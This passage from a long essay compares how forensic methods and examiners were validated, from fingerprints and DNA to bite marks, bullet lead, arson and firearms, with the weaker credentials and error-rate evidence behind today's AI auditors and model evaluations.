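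A suspicious client could have checked whether the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board had accredited the College, but few would have known the board existed. Accreditation is also voluntary, so a certifier's absence from the list proves little. Opposing lawyers were the main remaining safeguard. Cyril Wecht, the forensic pathologist who chaired the College's advisory board, said that any decent lawyer could expose a witness who had no other credentials. That may be true of a journalism student, but it is harder to expose someone like Hayne, who had real medical qualifications and needed the certificate only to fill a gap.

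According to Frontline's *Leah Bartos* page, the College quietly put its accounting division up for sale in April 2014, which prompted the mass resignation of an advisory board.

Clients who hire AI auditors will find certificates just as hard to judge. California's registry will list an auditor's certificates, but that will help clients only if they can find out what each one required. An open-book online examination would be worth even less now, because a candidate could have a chatbot answer the questions.

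### Do certified examiners make fewer errors?

The American College of Forensic Examiners is an extreme case, but there is little evidence on whether serious certificates identify better examiners. Wagoner (2019), in *How Does Training and Certification Affect the Perception of Accuracy*, noted that very little research had examined whether certification affects the accuracy of fingerprint examiners. Her survey of 404 examiners found that a certification requirement was associated with a stronger perception of accuracy, but the survey did not test their accuracy by having them compare prints.

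A better design is to give examiners cases with known answers and compare the results with their backgrounds. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) did this with 86 practising handwriting examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. Each examiner made up to 100 comparisons, deciding whether the same person had written two samples. The researchers looked for links between performance and 27 facts about the examiners.

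Only two of these were strongly associated with errors, and both concerned training. The researchers grouped together 63 examiners who had trained for at least two years under a supervisor and had not testified before finishing. The other 23 had trained for less time, taught themselves or testified before finishing their training. When examiners in the well-trained group declared that one person had written both samples, they were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% in the other group. The five examiners with the highest false positive rates were all in the less-trained group.

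The well-trained group was also more cautious, giving a definite answer in 35% of comparisons, compared with 60% for the less-trained group. The less-trained group therefore gave more correct definite answers, but also more wrong ones. Training seems to have taught people when not to give a definite answer, which matters a great deal in a criminal trial.

Hicklin and colleagues also asked about certification, but it was not one of the two factors with a strong association. They detected no link for education or years of experience. This was one study of volunteers in one field, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, it gives some reason to question schemes that admit people largely on degrees and years in the job.

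Tests within real casework have not shown whether certified examiners make fewer errors either. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases slipped into the work of 11 firearms examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Six of the examiners held a certificate from their professional association. Nobody declared a false match or a false exclusion, so the certified and uncertified examiners could not be compared on those errors. Two examiners also had to agree on every conclusion, so it would have been hard to credit either of them individually.

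The case for certification therefore rests mostly on common sense. An examination can exclude people who do not know the basics, and a code of conduct gives a board grounds to expel someone, but neither measures how often the remaining examiners are wrong.

### What an assessor inspects in a laboratory

Accreditation examines laboratory work more directly than certification does. An accreditor sends assessors, usually including someone from the same technical field, to check whether a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. In a toxicology laboratory, they might trace a finished case back from the report to the raw instrument data and the label on the tube. They watch analysts perform tests and ask for the validation study behind each method. They also check who authorised each analyst, when the instruments were last calibrated, how staff store samples,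 and what the laboratory did after its last mistake.

The accreditor then lists the tests it has assessed, and accreditation covers only those. A laboratory accredited to measure alcohol in blood may also analyse hair for drugs, but its certificate is no evidence that it does the hair tests properly. Lawyers and clients who see an accreditor's logo on a letterhead can easily miss this limit.

The assessors review a sample of the laboratory's files rather than repeating its casework, on a visit that the laboratory pays for and usually knows about in advance. They can confirm that a validation study exists and looks adequate, but they do not run their own. For evidence of accuracy, they rely heavily on proficiency tests, in which the laboratory analyses samples with known answers. Neuman and colleagues point out that the commonly used tests are open, meaning that analysts know they are being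 tested, and that the tests may not resemble real cases. The Houston laboratory, which was accredited, introduced its secret mock cases because it wanted a more realistic test.

Accreditation is also not designed to catch people who cheat. In 2017 Randox Testing Services, an accredited British toxicology company, told police that staff at its Manchester laboratory might have manipulated test data. The police had to review about 10,000 cases. An assessor who traces records back to their source can find a missing signature, but competently altered records will look fine.

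### Britain gives its regulator legal powers

The British government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007. The first regulator published codes of practice and told laboratories in them to become accredited, but for years the regulator had no power to compel them. The job became harder in 2012, when the government closed the Forensic Science Service, the state-owned company that had done much of the forensic work in England and Wales. Private firms and the police's own units took over its cases.

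Larger laboratories mostly complied, since police forces could make accreditation a condition of their contracts. The police's in-house units had no customer who could require it. Many forces, for instance, missed the regulator's October 2017 deadline for accrediting their work on phones and computers. The regulator could criticise them in her annual report but could not stop them from producing evidence.

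Parliament changed this with the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. The regulator must now write a code of practice for England and Wales and get Parliament's approval for it. The first code, which took effect on 2 October 2023, defines the forensic activities it covers and requires accreditation for many of them. If the regulator believes that someone's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice, he can investigate, demand documents and then issue a compliance notice. The notice may bar the provider from that activity until it fixes the problem. The provider can appeal to a tribunal. If it ignores the notice, the regulator can ask the High Court for an injunction.

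A court may take a breach of the code into account, so the defence has a reason to look for one. A breach is not a crime, though, and does not automatically make the evidence inadmissible. Britain kept the accreditors' inspections and added a public official who can act on bad results. Illinois will have no equivalent official for its AI auditors.

### Credentials now on sale to AI auditors

Several credentials for AI auditors are already available. ISACA, an international association of information-systems auditors, launched one called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own, and must answer 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. The certificate is far more serious than the one Bartos bought because the entry requirement excludes novices,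 but candidates do not have to examine an actual model or find faults in one.

Several training companies offer lead-auditor certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, some of them accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. Candidates typically take a course of about five days and an exam on the standard and on how to conduct an audit. The full title usually also requires several years of work and a few hundred hours of auditing. At PECB, a large Canadian certifier, someone who passes without that experience becomes a "provisional auditor". The auditing hours give candidates practice in reviewing management systems, but a person could become a lead auditor without ever having tested a model.

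ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors use it to check whether a certification body employs people who understand AI, allows enough time for each audit and stays impartial. They may also observe an audit. These checks make it harder for certification mills to become accredited, but they do not involve finding flaws in models.

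CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, began in 2026 to accredit firms that test the security of AI systems. This work is much closer to the technical part of an audit, because these firms attack models. CREST's established schemes assess a firm's methods, its handling of clients' data and the skills of its staff, and its examinations require individual penetration testers to break into systems built for the purpose. This tradition of practical examination makes CREST's accreditation the best precedent among the existing AI credentials. However, reviewing a firm's methods and past work is not equivalent to testing whether its staff can find a flaw hidden in a model.

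The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC includes quarterly technical tests of the customer's actual AI agent. If the testers find no flaw, the customer receives a good report, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the agent was sound or the testers were poor. To check the testers, someone would have to give them an agent with a known flaw.

These certificates still have some value. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own release procedure needs to know how to sample records and document a finding, and ISACA's examination or a lead-auditor course is relevant to that. The danger is that a client might rely on the same certificate when hiring her to judge a test of a model's bioweapons capabilities.

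### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves open

A company can make a similar mistake about its own certificate. To certify a management system, auditors first review the company's documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year for shorter checks. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

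ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and what criteria it uses, but lets the company choose those criteria. Suppose one developer hires biologists to spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a new model, while another asks the model twenty blunt questions and counts the refusals. Both could be certified if they wrote down their procedure, followed it, recorded the results and reviewed them at the right meeting. An alert auditor might well object to the twenty questions, but she would struggle to report them as a breach, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy for such a test and no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

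The certificate is even weaker evidence about any one model because developers release new models every few months, and the model a customer uses may not have existed when the auditors last visited.

An organisation that evaluates models could instead apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, as toxicology laboratories do. The assessors would examine particular tests and ask for the validation study for each, though few AI evaluators could produce a good one today.

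## How forensic methods were tested, and which ones failed

Forensic laboratories were once in much the same position as today's AI evaluators. Examiners could describe how they compared fingerprints or bullets, but hardly anyone had measured how often they were wrong. DNA testing drew attention to this in the 1990s because it could prove a convicted person innocent. By 2016 it had led to 342 exonerations in the United States. In many of those cases, a forensic expert had told the jury that a hair, a bullet or a bite mark linked the defendant to the crime.

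In 2009 the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review ordered by Congress. The committee found that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than DNA analysis could reliably trace evidence to a particular person or source. It put more blame on fragmented laboratories, uneven training and a lack of research than on a few bad analysts. President Obama later asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else scientists could do, and it responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). PCAST described what a convincing test of a method looks like, then checked whether anyone had carried one out.

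### A method that can work and an examiner who uses it properly

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it can work. The studies must measure how often an examiner gets the same result when she sees the same samples again, how often different examiners agree, and how often their answers are correct. These rates must be good enough for the method's intended use. "Validity as applied" concerns the individual case. The examiner must have shown in tests that she can use the method reliably, must have followed it, and must not claim more certainty than the studies support.

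In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The examiner had marked seven points in the print from Madrid, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's prints better. Later studies showed that fingerprint comparison can work, but it can still produce a false match when an examiner adjusts the evidence to fit a suspect.

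A laboratory can validate a standard DNA test step by step because each step follows a precise written procedure. But fingerprint and bullet comparisons depend on an examiner's judgment that two patterns are similar enough. The main association of firearms examiners defines a match as "sufficient agreement" between two sets of marks, which PCAST called circular because the association in effect defines sufficient agreement as enough to convince the examiner.

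Researchers therefore have to treat the examiner as a black box, giving many examiners pairs of samples whose origin the researchers know and counting the wrong answers. PCAST wanted the samples to be as poor as those from real crime scenes. Nobody in contact with the examiners should know the answers, and the researchers should fix their method of analysis before seeing any results. People with no stake in the outcome should be involved, and a second group should repeat the work.

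The council concluded that experience, certification, accreditation and codes of ethics cannot replace such studies.

### What a perfect score proves

Even if a study finds no errors, the true error rate could be well above zero. An examiner who makes, on average, one mistake in every 50 comparisons will get 20 in a row right about two times in three.

Statisticians therefore ask how high the error rate could be before a perfect score became implausible. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

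(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 trials without an error, the bound is 13.9%, or about one in seven. After 300, it is 1.0%. An expert could truthfully tell a jury "we found no errors" after either study, even though a very bad method could produce the first result. Researchers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to bring the bound down to one in a thousand. If a study finds errors, the bound is the value of p at which that many or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

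The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) casts doubt on this for black-box studies, in which each examiner answers many questions. Mistakes were concentrated among a few examiners in the first firearms study that PCAST considered well designed, where five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. If three examiners each answer 100 questions without a mistake, their 300 correct answers are good evidence about those three but weak evidence about the rest of the profession.

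### Fingerprints

In 1984 the Department of Justice called fingerprinting "infallible", although police had used it for most of a century without measuring its error rate. PCAST found only two studies that properly tested it, both done after the 2009 report.

FBI scientists and their collaborators ran the larger study, showing 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the task realistic, they chose the non-matching prints by searching a database of 58 million for close lookalikes. The examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.33%, or 1 in 306. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding about 7.5% of them.

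The Miami-Dade police ran the second study and found 42 false matches in 995 definite answers, or 4.2%, with an upper bound of 5.4% (1 in 18). The researchers thought 35 of those mistakes were probably clerical, such as writing down the wrong answer. Leaving them out would reduce the upper bound to 1 in 73, but PCAST counted them because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results. The Justice Department replied that the FBI laboratory's checks would have caught such a high error rate in real cases, which may be true, but it had no measurements to prove this.

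PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity, provided that the jury hears these figures. The figures would surprise most jurors. In one experiment, mock jurors estimated the false positive rate at 1 in 5.5 million.

### How DNA testing recovered from a bad start

Forensic scientists now judge other methods against DNA analysis, but the technique's first serious examination in court went badly. In 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police found a small bloodstain on the watch of a local handyman, Joseph Castro, and sent the blood to a company called Lifecodes.

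The laboratory cut the DNA into fragments with enzymes, sorted the fragments by length and recorded them as dark bands. Two samples matched if their bands lined up. Lifecodes reported that the blood on the watch matched Ponce's and that the chance of a coincidental match was about 1 in 189 million. But it had not consistently applied its own rule for how closely bands must line up. The sample from the watch also had two extra bands, which the company attributed to contamination without showing where they came from. Expert witnesses from both sides met without the lawyers and jointly declared the results unreliable.

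In *People v. Castro* (1989), the judge accepted DNA testing in principle but excluded the match because Lifecodes had not carried out the testing properly. PCAST's distinction between the two kinds of validity is similar, and the case may have influenced it, since the geneticist Eric Lander testified for Castro's defence and later co-chaired PCAST. Castro eventually pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so Lifecodes had probably reached the right answer, though nobody could have known that from the quality of its work.

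A second dispute was over how to calculate the rarity of a DNA profile. Laboratories looked up how common each band was in a broad group, such as Hispanic Americans, and multiplied the frequencies together. In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that this works only if people within each group choose partners at random. If people mostly marry within smaller communities, a combination of bands that is rare in the whole group might be fairly common in one community. Other geneticists replied that the effect was too small to matter.

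The National Research Council's 1992 report, *DNA Technology in Forensic Science*, tried to settle both arguments. For the laboratories, it recommended written procedures, fixed rules for declaring a match, accreditation and regular proficiency tests. For the odds, it proposed a deliberately cautious rule called the ceiling principle. Researchers would survey 15 to 20 distinct populations, and laboratories would use each band's highest frequency in any of them. Until the surveys were done, laboratories were to treat every band as having a frequency of at least 10%. Suppose a profile has eight bands from four places in the DNA, each band with a frequency of 5%. Simple multiplication gives odds of about 1 in 1.6 billion, whereas the 10% floor gives about 1 in 6 million.

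Many population geneticists disliked the rule because it had no basis in genetics. Over the next few years, researchers collected data from many more populations and found that the communities differed less than Lewontin and Hartl had feared. Meanwhile, laboratories adopted common quality guidelines, and in 1994 Congress authorised the FBI to set national standards. The Council's second report, *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), dropped the ceiling principle and returned to multiplication, with a small correction for shared ancestry.

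Four years of measurement had largely settled the argument about populations. But the odds of a coincidental match are only part of the error rate, because staff can also mix up tubes or contaminate a sample. PCAST noted that such mistakes are far more likely than a coincidental match. It also found that when several people's DNA is mixed together, an analyst's own judgment about who contributed is unreliable. Some computer programs had proved reliable on mixtures from three people, but only when each person had supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

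### Bite marks

Dentists who compare bite marks with a suspect's teeth have never shown that they can do the task. American courts have heard this evidence since at least 1954, when a Texas court accepted a comparison with a bitten piece of cheese.

In a 1975 bite-mark experiment described by PCAST, two examiners tried to match models of 24 volunteers' teeth to photographs of the marks those teeth had left in the skin of freshly slaughtered pigs. They were wrong 28% of the time with photographs taken immediately and 84% with photographs taken a day later. In 2001, ten examiners certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology averaged a false positive rate of 15.9%, even though the right set of teeth was among the choices in most of the tests.

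Supporters of bite-mark analysis had relied on the idea that everyone's teeth are unique. A widely cited 1984 paper put the chance of two people leaving the same mark at less than one in six trillion. That figure came from multiplying the frequencies of 12 measurements as if they were unrelated, without checking that they were. When other researchers scanned 344 sets of teeth, they found 32 matches across five teeth, although the same kind of calculation gave almost no chance of even one.

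The certifying board's own study was perhaps the most damaging. The board showed its certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries and asked three questions, including whether each injury was a human bite. The 38 examiners who finished reached at least 90% agreement on all three questions for only eight injuries.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, later reviewed the whole literature, about 400 publications according to Criminal Legal News. According to CSAFE (2022), a research centre for forensic statistics, NIST's 2022 draft concluded that the data supported none of the field's three premises: that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that examiners can interpret the result. The final version, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), came out 69 years after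 the Texas case, although evidence that examiners performed badly had been available for most of that time.

### Bullet lead

The FBI's bullet-lead analysts had a sound chemical test but drew conclusions that it could not support. If a bullet was too damaged to show marks from a gun, they measured the small amounts of elements such as antimony, arsenic and copper in its lead and compared them with the amounts in bullets from the suspect's home. If the amounts were indistinguishable, FBI witnesses sometimes told juries that the bullets came from the same box or batch. They gave this kind of evidence from the 1960s onwards.

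William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, and other critics challenged the FBI's bullet lead analysis, and in 2002 the bureau commissioned an outside review. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), appeared about 40 years after the method came into use. The committee approved of the instruments and of the elements the FBI had chosen to measure, and the bureau emphasised this in its press release, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*. But the committee also examined how bullets are made. It found that one uniform batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, that different batches could have the same composition, and that a single box could hold bullets from several batches. Bullets owned by people with no connection to each other could therefore match.

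The FBI's statistics made this worse, because its analysts sometimes grouped bullets A and C together when each resembled B, even if A and C differed noticeably. The committee recommended a different analysis and told experts to explain to juries how little a match proved. The FBI stopped the testing in 2005. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, reporters from the *Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* later found at least 250 cases in which prosecutors had used the testing, including more than a dozen in which convictions had been overturned or were being contested.

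### Arson

Fire investigators learned from older colleagues how to recognise arson. They believed that finely cracked glass meant a fire had become hot unusually fast, and that a puddle-shaped burn on the floor showed where someone had poured petrol. Textbooks repeated these claims in the 1960s. In 1977 a survey for the US Justice Department warned that the signs had received little or no scientific testing and recommended experiments, but investigators kept relying on the signs.

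One decisive test came in 1991 in Jacksonville, Florida, where prosecutors were preparing to try Gerald Lewis for a house fire that had killed six people. Lewis said the fire had started on a sofa, but investigators had seen burn patterns that they took as signs of petrol. The prosecutors hired two fire experts, John Lentini and John DeHaan, who found a similar house nearby that was due for demolition, furnished it the same way and set fire to the sofa without using petrol.

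Two men set a test fire in an empty house. In less than five minutes the room reached flashover, the point at which hot gases under the ceiling radiate enough heat to ignite almost everything below. Afterwards the floor had the same kind of burn patterns that had made Lewis a suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The test disproved one of the most important signs of arson, at least 20 years after those signs had entered the textbooks.

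Later that year a wildfire destroyed about 3,000 homes in the hills around Oakland, California. Lentini and two colleagues examined 50 of them and found cracked glass in 12, though nobody had poured petrol in any. In laboratory tests, rapid heating did not crack the glass this way, but spraying water on hot glass did. Water from firefighters' hoses had probably been causing the cracks that investigators had treated as evidence of arson for decades.

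Even without these myths, investigators find it very hard to tell where some fires started. In 2005, federal agents burned two rooms for about two minutes beyond flashover and asked 53 investigators to say in which quarter of each room the fire had started. Three of them were right about the first room, and three about the second. Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers for each room.

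### Did PCAST set the bar too high?

Prosecutors and many examiners rejected PCAST's standard. The FBI complained that PCAST had made up its own criteria and ignored studies that met them. PCAST asked for those studies, but the Justice Department ultimately had none to add, according to PCAST's addendum (PCAST, 2017).

In January 2021 the department published a longer reply. It argued that comparing patterns is not a form of measurement, that scientists can validate a method in many ways besides black-box studies, and that no single error rate fits laboratories and examiners who differ so widely. The last point is correct, but it supports doing more studies, with more laboratories and harder samples. The second point also has some merit, because experiments on why examiners go wrong can help them improve, which a count of errors cannot do by itself. Still, before an examiner tells a jury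 that two prints match, someone needs to have checked how often such statements are false.

Other critics think PCAST was too lenient in at least one respect. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) points out that PCAST approved fingerprint comparison on the strength of two studies, and that researchers have since added only one more of the same kind. Examiners also have no standard procedure, so an average error rate combines the results of examiners' different methods. The paper contrasts this with eyewitness research, in which psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on how to conduct identity parades. Even in well-run parades, about a third of real witnesses pick someone the police know to be innocent, but the experiments have shown police which procedures reduce the errors. The paper therefore treats validity as a matter of degree.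 This seems more accurate than PCAST's pass-or-fail judgment, though a judge still has to decide whether to admit the evidence.

### Firearms and the answer "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare the tiny marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Older studies of their accuracy reported almost no errors, but many used a "closed set", in which the gun that fired each test bullet was always among the choices. Examiners could get a perfect score by picking the closest match. The director of the Defense Department's forensic laboratory compared such studies to a Sudoku puzzle, because each answer helps with the next. In studies where the right gun might be missing, PCAST found false positive rates about 100 times higher.

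The laboratory paid for a better study, which the Ames Laboratory in Iowa completed in 2014. Examiners made 22 false matches in 1,443 definite answers on cartridge cases from different guns, or 1.5%. PCAST accepted the design but wanted another study before it would call the method valid. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reported a second study, with 173 volunteers, and estimated false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases.

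These low figures depend on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers, which examiners may give when they cannot decide. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the results for pairs from different sources. In the table, d is the number of false matches, e is the number of inconclusive answers, and f is the number of correct exclusions.

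| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Formula | FBI fingerprint study | Bullets in the 2021 study* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | d / (d + e + f) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Left out | d / (d + f) | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Wrong | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 21% | 58% |

*Examiners who excluded at least one pair because of fine individual marks.

None of these rules is satisfactory. The first rewards an examiner who never gives a definite answer, and the last penalises one for admitting that a bullet is too battered to compare. PCAST preferred the middle rule because prosecutors mostly rely on definite answers, but it can also mislead. Some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun on the basis of fine marks unless they have the gun itself. Examiners who follow such a policy can never correctly exclude a pair with the same general features, so even one false match gives them a false positive rate of 100% under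 PCAST's rule.

Luby and Kadane suggest looking at the pattern. If every examiner finds the same bullet inconclusive, the bullet is probably the problem. If a few examiners call nearly everything inconclusive, the problem is more likely to be those examiners. The researchers measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items, then count the examiners' share of the total variation as failures:

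share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

The share was 20% for fingerprints from different fingers, which gives an overall failure rate of about 4%. For bullets from different guns, the share was 87% among the examiners in the table, and the failure rate was about 51%. Most of the bullet failures were failures to exclude the wrong gun, not false matches. The failure rate also depends on which items are tested. The bullet study used only one brand of ammunition, which may have made the items more alike and the examiners' share larger.

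In that study, examiners gave no definite answer for 66% of the bullet pairs from different guns, but for only 22% of those from the same gun. An inconclusive answer was therefore modest evidence that the bullets came from different guns. A prosecutor who tells a jury that "inconclusive" means "could be a match" may be presenting evidence against a match as if it supported one.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), written by NIST scientists, proposes another way to treat inconclusive answers. It would ask first whether the examiner followed the method, and then how well the method separates matching from non-matching pairs. An inconclusive answer could then be appropriate or inappropriate under the method's rules without being right or wrong about the gun. This would give courts better information than a single percentage, but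 it requires rules clear enough to follow, and "sufficient agreement" is too vague. A newer bullet study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024), advises against quoting overall rates because its results varied so much with the circumstances.

Some statisticians go further. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that every such study is too flawed to establish validity and that the error rates remain unknown. Critics often object that the participants are volunteers, who may be better than average examiners. The FBI and Ames researchers reply in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* that no data show that volunteers are better.

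Volunteers also know they are taking a test, which may change how they answer. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis, led by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, of the mock cases at the Houston laboratory. In it, examiners who realized a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If that holds elsewhere, examiners in black-box studies may be avoiding hard questions they would answer in real cases. But the analysis covers only 11 examiners in one laboratory, other researchers dispute it, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

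*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 commercial proficiency test that produced far worse results than the black-box studies. About 280 examiners compared a known bullet with others, three of which came from a different gun with the same general features. In comparisons with those three, the examiners wrongly declared a match 19.2% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about half the time. Excluding the inconclusive answers, as PCAST recommended, raises the error rate to 37%. The examiners' association investigated and ruled out mixed-up samples. Some of the examiners who erred told its committee that they had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and had guessed.

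## What it would take to validate an AI evaluation

Firearms examination has error rates, though examiners and their critics dispute them. AI evaluators mostly have only scores, and an auditor must make several assumptions to draw a conclusion from a score.

Suppose a developer gives its new model 50 tasks involved in making a biological weapon, and the model fails them all. The developer wants its auditor to write that the model cannot help anyone make such a weapon. That conclusion extends the result of 50 attempts to everyone who will ever use the model, including people who try much harder than the testers did. To reach it, the auditor has to assume that the tasks resemble the real work, that the testers got the best out of the model, that the marking was correct, and that the developer will release the same model it tested. Luck also matters, because a model that fails 50 independent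 tasks could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a fingerprint examiner's perfect score.

Establishing that a safeguard works is at least as hard. Testers can show that a filter stopped every attack they tried, but real attackers will look for attacks the testers missed.

### Whether the tasks match the claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A multiple-choice quiz on virology tests a model's knowledge of viruses, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could coach an amateur through months of failed laboratory work.

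*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 conference articles with a team of 29 experts. Each article introduced a benchmark for language models, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an article's suggestion that its design better captured what users wanted.

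These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that were coded twice (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and covers only published benchmarks, so the confidential tests that developers now run for weapons risks may be better or worse.

A test can have flaws that are hard to see from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles awkward numbers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioners' body language. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports a similar problem in benchmarks, where simple surface features of the questions can predict the answers. A model could use those features to score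 well without the ability being tested.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how far a careful test can still be from ordinary work. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's day of work.

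Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He had to convert scores from a different index to make the comparison, and the companies may define a task differently, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

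### How hard the testers tried

A model that completes a task can do it, but if a model fails, the testers may just have given it poor instructions or too little time. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation".

METR starts by running a new model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check afterwards whether it had enough computing budget. Using separate tasks reduces the risk that staff will fit the setup to the tasks they score. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and people who want to misuse a model can spend far longer.

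Weak elicitation produces false negatives, and a developer has little reason to complain about a false negative on a test for dangerous abilities. The answer format alone can cause a false negative. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult to produce. A model that refuses to answer may also look incapable until somebody gets around the refusal.

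A careful toxicologist reports a negative result as "none detected" and gives the lowest concentration that her method reliably finds. An AI evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something could similarly state how many hours the testers spent, what tools they gave the model and whether they had a version without safeguards. This would be less precise than a concentration, since nobody knows how much ability a given amount of effort will reveal, but it would help readers judge how far to trust the negative result.

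Some evaluators are already cautious in this way. In September, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. For a broader view, it referred readers to a later assessment that used much more of Anthropic's internal information.

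### Noise in the score

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. METR does publish its uncertainty, which is sometimes very large.

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The estimate of h becomes uncertain when a model succeeds at nearly everything, because few of the tasks are hard enough to show the limit of its ability. Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

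Running the same tasks again would help only a little. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand more runs would measure its success rate on those tasks more precisely but wouldn't show how it would do on others. METR needs more long tasks, which are expensive partly because it has to pay skilled people to attempt them. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the others (METR, 2026).

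The human times therefore add their own error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by about as much as one person typically differs from another. The rate at which horizons double moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so an auditor could rely on the trend more than on the figure for the model she is auditing.

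The unit is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks hardly got harder for the AI systems as human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes, but they did get harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

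### Marking by machine

Evaluators can't read thousands of long answers, so they leave most of the marking to software. Often the software simply compares each answer with the correct one, but 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used another language model for at least some of the marking.

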